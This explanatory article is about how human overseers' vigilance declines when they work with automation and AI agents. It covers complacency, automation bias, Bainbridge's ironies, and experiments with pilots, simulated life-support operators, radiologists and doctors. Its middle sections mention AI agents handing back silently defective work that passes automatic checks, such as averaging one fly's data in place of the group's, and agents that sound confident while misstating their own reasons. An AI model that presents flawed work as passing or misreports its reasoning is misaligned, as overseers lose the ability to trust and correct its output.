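# How working with AI colleagues changes the standards and vigilance of human overseers

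## What human overseers do, and what changes when AI shares the work

Human oversight of AI means checking what an AI system produces or does, and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. The overseer does this work and answers for the result. The overseer may be a doctor signing a report that software drafted, a mechanic certifying a repair that a diagnostic program suggested, or a developer approving code that no human wrote. Lawmakers rely heavily on such people. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the European Union's AI Act expects overseers of high-risk systems to interpret the output, watch for their own over-reliance and override the system when necessary. Engineers and psychologists began studying people who supervise machines long before modern AI, in factories and cockpits, and found that supervision is a distinct job that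 can go wrong in its own ways. AI systems that take on whole assignments have revived an old worry that people who do this job for long enough may check less, know less, expect less of the work and stop reporting what they find.

### One approval, four tasks

Software developers have gone furthest in handing assignments to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who supervise agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One developer said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." The code is part of a larger system, and other people make decisions in meetings on the assumption that this developer knows how it works.

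Suppose the agent has prepared a pull request, a proposed change to shared software that a colleague reviews before merging it. The developer first has to notice that something is wrong. For example, the new code may refer to a class (a named building block of the program) that does not exist, a mistake another interviewee had met. The developer then has to judge whether the missing class is a slip or a sign that the agent misread the whole assignment. The next step is to act on that judgement. One interviewee found that an agent seldom recovered when redirected mid-run, so the developer had to stop it and start again. Every regenerated version needs a fresh review because the agent may have changed other parts of the code too. Finally, the developer reports the fault to teammates, in an incident log, or in the file of standing instructions that the agent loads before each job.

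Noticing, judging, acting and reporting can fail separately. A developer may spot an odd line of code and wrongly decide that it is harmless, or see the danger but lack the authority to stop the release. A developer who fixes the fault without telling anyone protects the product, but the organisation doesn't learn about the problem. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that companies building agents readily give users buttons for acting (pause, approve, undo) but put much less work into helping them know what the agent can do and see what it has done. Overseers get little benefit from these controls if they cannot tell when to use them.

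### Detectors, recommenders and agents

How much of this work is left to the overseer depends on what the machine does. An alarm in a control room, or a program that marks suspicious patches on a scan, does part of the noticing. The overseer still judges, acts and reports, and must also notice whatever the detector misses, including a breakdown of the detector itself.

An AI system that makes recommendations also supplies a judgement. In March 2026, after a run of outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that an engineer in one incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Because the engineer took the action, their assessment of the advice was the last human safeguard, and assessing it properly meant checking how old the wiki page was. The extent of AI's role in the wider run of outages is disputed. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times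 report that an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference was removed before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

An agent notices, judges, acts and hands over the outcome, and the overseer then has to perform all four tasks on work the agent has already finished. Passi and Singh observed this in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The proper method is to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the answer fell within the allowed tolerance and passed the automatic check. The team found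 the fault only when it reconstructed the agent's steps. This was a silent defect, an error in AI work that passes the available automatic checks, and an incident log that counted only wrong answers would not have included it.

Overseers also need to watch the actions an agent takes to produce its result. A command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that many who read the code carefully still allowed some kinds of action without checking them closely.

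Agents are now common in software and scarce almost everywhere else. Wu and colleagues note that 31% of developers reported using them in the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Some of that increase may come from who answered the smaller survey, but Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for shared code, with signs of coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Medicine and aircraft maintenance are far behind in the one broad count available. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic classified 998,481 actions that agents took through its developer interface. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. The sample included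 agents that fetch patients' medical records, though Anthropic could not always tell real uses from simulated ones. These are shares of a single company's traffic, and a hospital may use plenty of AI that flags or recommends without running any agents.

### What "colleague" adds to "tool"

Some companies now present AI agents as staff. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft, and 23% said that their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. Much of this is branding, since the software is often identical to what other firms call a tool. But working with an agent does differ from working with a spreadsheet, first in how the user gives instructions. A spreadsheet user chooses each step, while an agent's user states a goal and leaves the steps open, which Passi and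 Singh describe as delegating discretion as well as action. The overseer is still responsible for the agent's choices, including some he or she may never see. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that each prompt set off about ten actions. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and about 20% of the decisions on how to do it.

An AI agent hands back finished work, which is harder to read than one's own. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to change a font size in agent-written code and spent a good while working out how the code fit together. Agents also explain their work fluently, and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Human colleagues tend to sound unsure when they are out of their depth, which helps a reviewer,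 but another of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons a tenth of the time and sounded confident throughout.

Wiles and colleagues tested whether labeling an AI as an employee changes how managers review its work and assign responsibility for it. They gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors, and varied only the stated source of the drafts: an AI tool, an AI employee named ALEX-3, or a human employee named Alex. Across the 813 managers in the final sample, the label made no detectable difference. But among managers whose firms already included AI on the org chart, the "AI employee" label lowered a combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms by 7 points from a base of 44, or about 16%. These managers also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points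 more to the AI. The "human employee" label produced no such drop in accuracy, so they were not simply treating the AI as they would a junior employee.

That result deserves some caution because it rests on a minority of the sample, and those firms are larger and more often in technology or finance. The researchers did check firm size, industry and managers' own AI use, and found that none of them reproduced the pattern. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a published summary of the work, reports 18% fewer errors found but omits the restriction to firms with AI on the org chart. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that calling AI an "employee" reduces error detection at all firms, which the draft does not show.

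### Bainbridge's ironies

Many of these difficulties are older than AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. By an irony she meant an outcome directly opposite to the one expected. Designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but they then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection and often the hardest part of the job.

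Automation leaves human operators with two duties, watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill that fades without practice. In Bainbridge's example of adjusting a process by hand, an experienced operator brings it smoothly to the new level with a few moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also start without a feel for the plant's current state. Operators who ran processes by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.

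Watching is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance, or sustained attention to rare signs of trouble, which had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Engineers therefore add alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The deeper problem is that management may have installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator. Bainbridge called monitoring an impossible task in that case, because the operator cannot check the computer's decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable overall.

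The first automated plants worked partly because the people monitoring them had once run them by hand, and later recruits would not have that experience. Operators of a very reliable system almost never need to step in, so the most successful automation may require the most spending on training. About three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the ironies remained, although the machines had become faster and more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues now extend the argument to AI agents and claim that oversight itself degrades the overseer.

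Bainbridge's account of operators fits the oversight of AI agents well, but not perfectly. Her operator watches a display on which little happens, while a developer reviewing an agent's work more often has too much to read, and can usually pause the work to read it. Passi and Singh describe a team of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Bainbridge's point about checking only whether decisions look acceptable applies better to agents. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed judged finished code largely by whether the agent's plan had looked sensible, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

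### Attention, skill, motivation and standards

Overseers can become less vigilant through a decline in attention, skill, motivation or shared standards, and these call for different remedies. Attention is whether overseers look closely enough and keep looking. Skill is whether they can recognise a fault and correct it. Motivation is whether they think checking is worth the effort and is their responsibility. Shared standards, or norms, are what members of a profession expect of each other, written down or not, such as reading every line before approving it or getting a second signature.

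Any of these can decline without the others. A tired expert, for example, has the skill but lacks the attention. Users already distinguish some of these worries. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes adjustable limits on what coding agents may do alone, includes a survey of 21 experienced users, of whom 13 feared that subtle bugs would slip through review and 12 feared losing their own understanding of the code. Tighter review might ease the first fear but would do little for someone who no longer understands the code.

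Motivation is harder to observe, but the org-chart experiment gives some evidence of it. The managers who caught fewer errors under the "AI employee" label also asked more often for someone else to check the documents, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. This suggests that they didn't simply trust the AI more. Emma Wiles described their attitude as "it's already not my job" in an interview with HRD, a human-resources publication.

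A team shares its standards, so they can slip without any one member becoming careless. Futurism relayed Amazon employees' accounts of two outages involving the company's AI coding tools. The employees said that the tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and that engineers finalised the changes without the second person's approval that was normally required. Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence. In a statement quoted by GeekWire, it blamed a misconfigured role (a wrongly set access permission) and said that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Even if Amazon is right about the cause, the employees' account describes a lapse in team procedure that testing the engineers' eyesight or knowledge would not have revealed.

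### Why less checking need not mean less commitment

An overseer who checks less than before may have stopped caring, or may have learned where checking is worthwhile. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers deliberately adjusting how closely they checked to suit the work. Developers read an agent's changes to an established system closely, in one case more strictly than they would a person's, but a developer who built throwaway demonstrations was content to let the agent "just run wild." That developer would look negligent if judged only by the number of lines read, but the stakes were lower.

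Overseers can also shift their effort to a different stage of the job. The same developers spent time beforehand writing instructions, listing forbidden actions and making plans with the agent, largely to have less to review afterwards. Records of Claude Code use show that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. That is plausible, though not every interruption is an act of supervision. About a third supplied missing context or a correction, while others happened because the agent was slow or the user wanted to take the next step themselves.

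More checking does not always improve oversight. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. People also filled in the plant logs without taking in what they wrote, which is a reason not to measure oversight by counting checks. To show that oversight has declined, a researcher needs to know how often the system errs, how much harm an error would do, and how many errors get past the person. The last is seldom known in ordinary work because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. Wiles and colleagues could measure it because they had planted the errors themselves.

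## Complacency: checking reliable systems less

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after a run of good results. To identify it, a researcher has to know how much a person checked and how much checking was warranted. Measuring what people check has become fairly routine, but psychologists still argue about how much checking is warranted.

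The term "complacency" came from aviation, where NASA's incident-reporting scheme used it as a category. The scheme's coding manual defined it as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", based on an unjustified belief that all is well (quoted in Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*). Under this definition, complacency is a state of mind. Later researchers mostly defined it by behaviour instead, so in their sense even a worried and conscientious overseer is complacent if he or she checks too few of the relevant readings.

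Complacency is easily confused with trust, boredom, fatigue and the vigilance decrement. Trust is a belief about how well the system works, and people can trust a system and still check it because the stakes are high. Boredom is a feeling that comes from having too little to do, and fatigue is a loss of capacity that tends to affect everything a person does. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection during a long watch, which lay behind Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Norman Mackworth documented it in Britain in the 1940s by asking people to watch a pointer step round a dial and report the occasional double step. Unlike Mackworth's watchers, a complacent overseer relies on a machine and usually has plenty of other work to do.

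### The flight-simulator experiment

Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America found a way to measure complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. The 1992 report describes the main one, in which 24 adults did three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised a computer that monitored four temperature and pressure meters.

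Occasionally a pointer on one of the meters drifted from its normal position. Usually the computer detected the drift, lit a red warning and reset the meter within four seconds. When the computer did not detect it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key before the fault corrected itself.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In the constant-reliability group, the computer caught 14 faults in every block for half of the people and 9 in every block for the rest. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Both groups therefore had an average of 4.5 missed faults to find per block.

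The groups did not differ reliably in the first block. In each of the next eleven blocks, people whose computer kept changing caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring, and the constant group improved but did not catch up.

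Several more ordinary explanations for the difference do not fit the results. Both groups had been equally good at spotting faults by hand beforehand, and they responded equally fast. The variable group steered and managed fuel just as well as the other group, so it did not catch more faults by neglecting its other work. Fatigue is an unlikely cause because everyone worked for the same length of time.

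Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from an idea of the psychologist Ellen Langer. She held that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view if the device always appears in the same way. People have no chance to form a fixed view of a computer whose reliability changes every ten minutes. Langer's idea also fits a finding that surprised the researchers. Within the constant group, people supervised the computer no better when it caught only 9 of the 16 faults than when it caught 14, with no significant difference between the two. At least in this range, supervision depended on whether the computer's reliability was steady rather than on how high it was. The researchers suggested that even if the computer had been 99% reliable or better, complacency could limit how well person and computer together coped with a total breakdown, though they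 did not test such high levels.

In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task. People detected failures very efficiently, and varying the computer's reliability no longer made a difference. If boredom explained poor detection, people should have done worse with this one quiet task than with three, since they had more reason to be bored.

### Checking a machine's diagnosis

Many overseers today do more than watch meters: they receive a finished judgement and have to decide whether to accept it. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology designed experiments to study that decision. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to run a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an alarm came on and the student had to identify the cause, such as a leaking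 valve or a faulty sensor, and order the right repair. At the same time, the student had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

Some students did all this by hand. The others had one of three computer aids. The simplest named the fault, the second also listed what to do about it, and the most automated carried out the whole repair once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told the students with an aid that it was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

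The display hid each reading until the student clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds. The computer's log therefore recorded which readings each student had opened before accepting a diagnosis. The researchers had worked out beforehand which readings each fault required, usually two to four, so they could calculate how much of the necessary checking a student had done.

By this measure the students were diligent. They opened about 93.5% of the necessary readings, and the figure held steady through two hours of correct diagnoses. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but inessential, which looks more like learning than slacking. But confirming the hardest faults took more work, because a student had to operate a control and watch what happened, and students with the most automated aid tended to skip that step.

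Near the end of the two hours, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted it. Only one of the 14 students working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. The degree of automation made no significant difference. Six students accepted the error with the simplest aid, seven with the middle one and five with the most automated. But with only 14 students in each group, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

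The log showed that 11 of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed, and the readings contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error had spent longer on each reading once the numbers didn't fit, while those who missed it had continued at their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues called this "looking but not seeing".

Students using the aids still got nearly every ordinary diagnosis right, compared with 91% for those working by hand. When the researchers took the aids away for a final block, students diagnosed faults as well as they had at the start. Only those who had used the most automated aid failed to improve at steadying the oxygen level by hand.

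*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gave a first account of a follow-up study with 88 students that tested more directly whether people look without seeing. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, six of them without opening everything they needed to check it. Of the other five, four could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much too low. The fifth student had seen the contradiction and remembered it, but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason.

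The same experiment tested the effect of seeing the aid fail early. Half of the students saw it make a mistake at the start of the session. Two of these 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking did not decline as trust returned. An overseer's stated trust is therefore a poor guide to how much they check.

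Among students who had never seen the aid fail, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make them more likely to accept a wrong one, which fits poorly with the usual view that success breeds complacency. Six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after 20. These numbers are small, and the researchers acknowledge that a session lasts hours, while complacency at work may take months or years to develop. But having seen the aid fail at least once mattered more here than the length of its good record, and Manzey and colleagues suggest using such failures in training.

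### An account based on attention

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain findings like these mainly through attention. In their account, people who have more to attend to than they can manage have to ration their attention, and a task that a machine already handles is an obvious one to attend to less.

People tend to check a consistent machine less than an erratic one, and to check less when their workload is heavy. Some are also more willing than others to leave a machine alone. People who check less may skip some readings, or open them without thinking about what they show. Either way, they understand less of what the system is doing.

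Checking a reliable system less usually does no harm, because the system is usually right. The person saves effort, sees no bad result, and may check a little less next time. Reichenbach and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop that can strengthen itself. When the person notices a failure, an opposite loop starts, in which they trust the system less and pay more attention to it. Their results suggest the second loop is much stronger, since a single failure outweighed many successes.

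On this account, the effect in the flight simulator disappeared when people had only the meters to watch because no other task competed for their attention. The account also explains how someone can open every reading and still miss the error. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore treated complacency and automation bias (using a system's output instead of searching for evidence oneself) as overlapping effects, both centred on attention. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it.

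A computer simulation lends some support to an explanation of complacency that doesn't involve self-satisfaction. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) models human performance with a network of simple connected units. The network reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the effect of periodically returning control to the operator. The network has no pride or contentment, so the pattern doesn't require them. However, matching the results cannot establish that people produce the pattern in the same way as the network.

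The attention account has its own weakness, because it involves so many interacting features of the person, the machine and the situation that it can be made to fit almost any result after the fact.

### The dispute over the concept

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) had already made a broader complaint of this kind in *Human factors and folk models*. Complacency was their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. Suppose a pilot fails to notice that the autopilot has disconnected, and investigators blame complacency. If their only evidence of complacency is the missed disconnection, they haven't explained why the pilot missed it.

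Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that no observation can disprove a folk model, and that people soon apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to rely less on inferred states of mind and describe what people do.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered this line of criticism in 2008. They defended the concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They argued that a large body of experiments supports these concepts, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires. They also maintained that each concept is distinct from the person's performance, and that evidence can count against it.

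Explaining a missed error by complacency is circular if the miss is the only evidence of complacency. Researchers can avoid this by measuring checking separately. The 1993 experiment inferred complacency from the number of failures people missed. The Berlin experiments used a log that showed what each student had opened before anyone knew whether he or she would catch the error. This measure could also provide evidence against complacency, and it did in the first experiment, where most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not skipped any necessary reading. The charge that nothing can falsify the concept therefore fails against the Berlin measure, but it still has force against accident reports that infer complacency from the accident.

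Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once, so even a person who divides attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. A low rate of checking, however well recorded, does not prove complacency either. The researcher has to work out the best rate first and then show that the person checked less often than that.

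This is a serious problem for the 1993 experiment. The researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the computer would handle the meters, although they added that it was imperfect and needed supervision. Someone who followed that instruction would look at the meters less. But the variable group caught many more failures with no measurable loss on the other tasks, which suggests that the constant group had attention to spare. Complacency is therefore the more likely explanation, though the extra monitoring may have taken effort that the scores did not reflect.

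*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply a missing standard for good monitoring by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, and complacency caused by good results should have made them less efficient. Their poor monitoring may have come partly from still learning the job.

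The Berlin measure only partly addresses Moray and Inagaki's argument, because it shows what a complete check requires but not whether one is worth the effort.

### When a check is worth making

A simple formula makes their objection concrete. An overseer should check a piece of work when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the work contains an error, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

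Suppose a developer reviews changes written by an AI agent. A review catches 70% of errors and takes $10 of the developer's time, and an error that gets through costs $2,000. If 2% of changes contain an error, a review is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × 2,000 = $28, so the developer should do it. If an improved agent makes errors in only 0.2% of changes, a review is worth $2.80, less than it costs. Reviews break even at about one error in 140 changes.

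A developer who stops reading every change after the agent improves is checking less but is not complacent. If the company then moves the agent to its payment system, where an error costs $20,000, a review is worth $28 again. A developer who still doesn't read every change has become complacent without any change in behaviour.

The chance that a review catches an error, d, matters as much. The Berlin students who opened the right readings without taking them in spent the time that checking takes but got little benefit from it. If inattention cuts the developer's chance of finding an error from 70% to 20%, a review at the original 2% error rate is worth only $8. The developer would do better to review properly or spend the time elsewhere.

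The formula is a reasonable way to judge a checking policy, but it describes the reviewer poorly because it assumes a fixed d. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticise their field for treating people as components of a work system, a habit they trace to Newton and the mechanical philosophy of the eighteenth century. A valve may have a stable failure rate, but a reviewer's chance of finding an error depends on the hour, the workload and what the reviewer expects to find.

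### How checking less hides errors

The developer in the example also knows p, but real overseers have to estimate it. Many will base their estimate on the errors they have noticed, and someone who checks less notices fewer errors.

Suppose the agent still makes errors in 2% of changes and handles 1,000 of them. A developer who reviews every change and catches 70% of the errors will find 14. A developer with the same catch rate who reviews a random tenth of the changes will find between one and two on average. If both divide the errors they have seen by all 1,000 changes, the second developer's estimate of the agent's error rate will be about a tenth of the first's.

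| Share of changes reviewed | Errors found per 1,000 changes | Apparent error rate | Apparent worth of a $10 review | Actual worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 1.4% | $19.60 | $28 |
| Half | 7 | 0.7% | $9.80 | $28 |
| One in ten | 1.4 | 0.14% | $1.96 | $28 |

Once the developer reviews fewer than about half of the changes, experience seems to show that reviewing wastes money. The developer naturally responds by reviewing even less, which makes the agent look better still. The developer has not been lazy or unreasonable at any point, given what he or she has seen.

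Dividing the errors found by the number of changes reviewed, instead of by all the changes, removes most of the bias, but the estimated error rate still depends partly on luck. Someone who reviews 100 changes from this agent has about a one-in-four chance of finding no errors. A reviewer who checks only a small share of the changes will also be slow to notice if the agent gets worse, for instance after an update or a move to harder work.

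Overseers can correct their estimate of a system's reliability when they learn of its errors some other way, such as from a customer's complaint or a crashed program, but they may never learn of defects that pass the automatic checks. Participants in the 1993 experiment were in much the same position, because a fault that they and the computer both missed corrected itself after ten seconds and the green light stayed on. This may partly explain why they supervised the worse computer no more closely than the better one. Those who seldom looked at the meters had little chance to discover how often the computer failed.

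## Automation bias: accepting wrong advice, with evidence from medicine

Automation bias means using a system's output in place of one's own search for evidence. When the system is wrong, this leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it.

Software that reads electrocardiograms sometimes reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in patients who do not have it. A doctor who accepts the reading and prescribes a blood thinner makes an error of commission. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted such wrong readings in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drug treatment in 10%. A radiologist who misses a tumour on a mammogram because the software did not mark it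 makes an error of omission.

### Not looking, not seeing and overruling the evidence

A doctor can accept the false heart reading without looking at the tracing, look at it but fail to take in that the beats are evenly spaced, or notice the even beats and decide that the software must be right. Manzey and colleagues found all three kinds of error in their follow-up experiment with the simulated life-support system, though only one student knowingly went against the readings. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but four could recall everything they had checked, so the readings were not especially hard to remember.

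A rule that doctors must open the tracing before signing would help only those who would otherwise not look at it. In two earlier studies by the same group, 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not looked at the tracing, and few had checked the diagnosis properly.

### The cockpit experiments

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center developed the concept of automation bias in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment on whether people who miss events when using automation would miss them anyway. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that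 announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the correct information was on the same screen. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for students working alone, because the aid was usually right.

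The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it signaled about 81% of events when it actually signaled 94%. Exaggerated faith in its accuracy therefore cannot fully explain why they followed it.

Professional pilots made the same errors in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias*. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of whether the study had made them so, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, perhaps because careful people tend to feel responsible. When explaining their decisions, pilots also tended to "remember" signals that they had expected but that had never appeared. A professional's account of what they checked is therefore weak evidence that the check took place.

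### Radiologists and deliberately wrong ratings

In the best-known experiment in medicine, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a rating to show beside each image and presented it as coming from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to give the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

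| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. Inexperienced readers were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made the image look worse than it was.

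The study did not test the radiologists without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The table compares scores after wrong advice with scores after right advice, and right advice probably raised some scores. The radiologists might also have misjudged some of the 12 images on their own. The wrong suggestions therefore probably lowered scores by less than the gap between the columns, though the 60-point fall among inexperienced radiologists seems too large for these two factors to explain fully.

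AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten screening readers interpret cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. The analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers made more errors of omission on those cancers when they used the tool, and their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 39%, compared with 71% unaided.

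The readers' eye movements barely changed. On the missed cancers, they fixated 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. These changes are so small that the readers probably hadn't stopped looking. They may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it, or not taken it in, but these averages can't show where on the image they looked.

The tool's false alarms did not have the same effect. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The marks came with scores, which may explain the improvement. On one healthy mammogram, the tool's three marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly called that image suspicious without the tool, and two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them, even though the marks were meant as warnings.

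### Doctors given flawed advice by language models

A language model's written diagnosis, with reasons, is harder for a doctor to check than a mark on a scan. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that such answers can be partly right, and that models generate invented facts in the same confident style as true ones.

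The most direct trial, described in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. The researchers inserted deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six patients for 22 of the doctors, and left the advice unchanged for the other 22. Three assessors marked the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had received which advice.

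Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with sound advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

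Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so these figures compare flawed advice with sound advice. They don't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. KAUST's announcement of a talk about the research, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), wrongly describes the comparison group as unassisted.

The 14 points may also understate how much a wrong answer influences a doctor who reads it. Half of the advice in the flawed group was sound, and only about 70% of doctors in either group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

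*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a smaller 2026 experiment in which most participants were nurses, measured trust separately from behaviour. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They seem to have had doubts that they didn't act on. The researchers suggest that people may accept advice because it is plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify.

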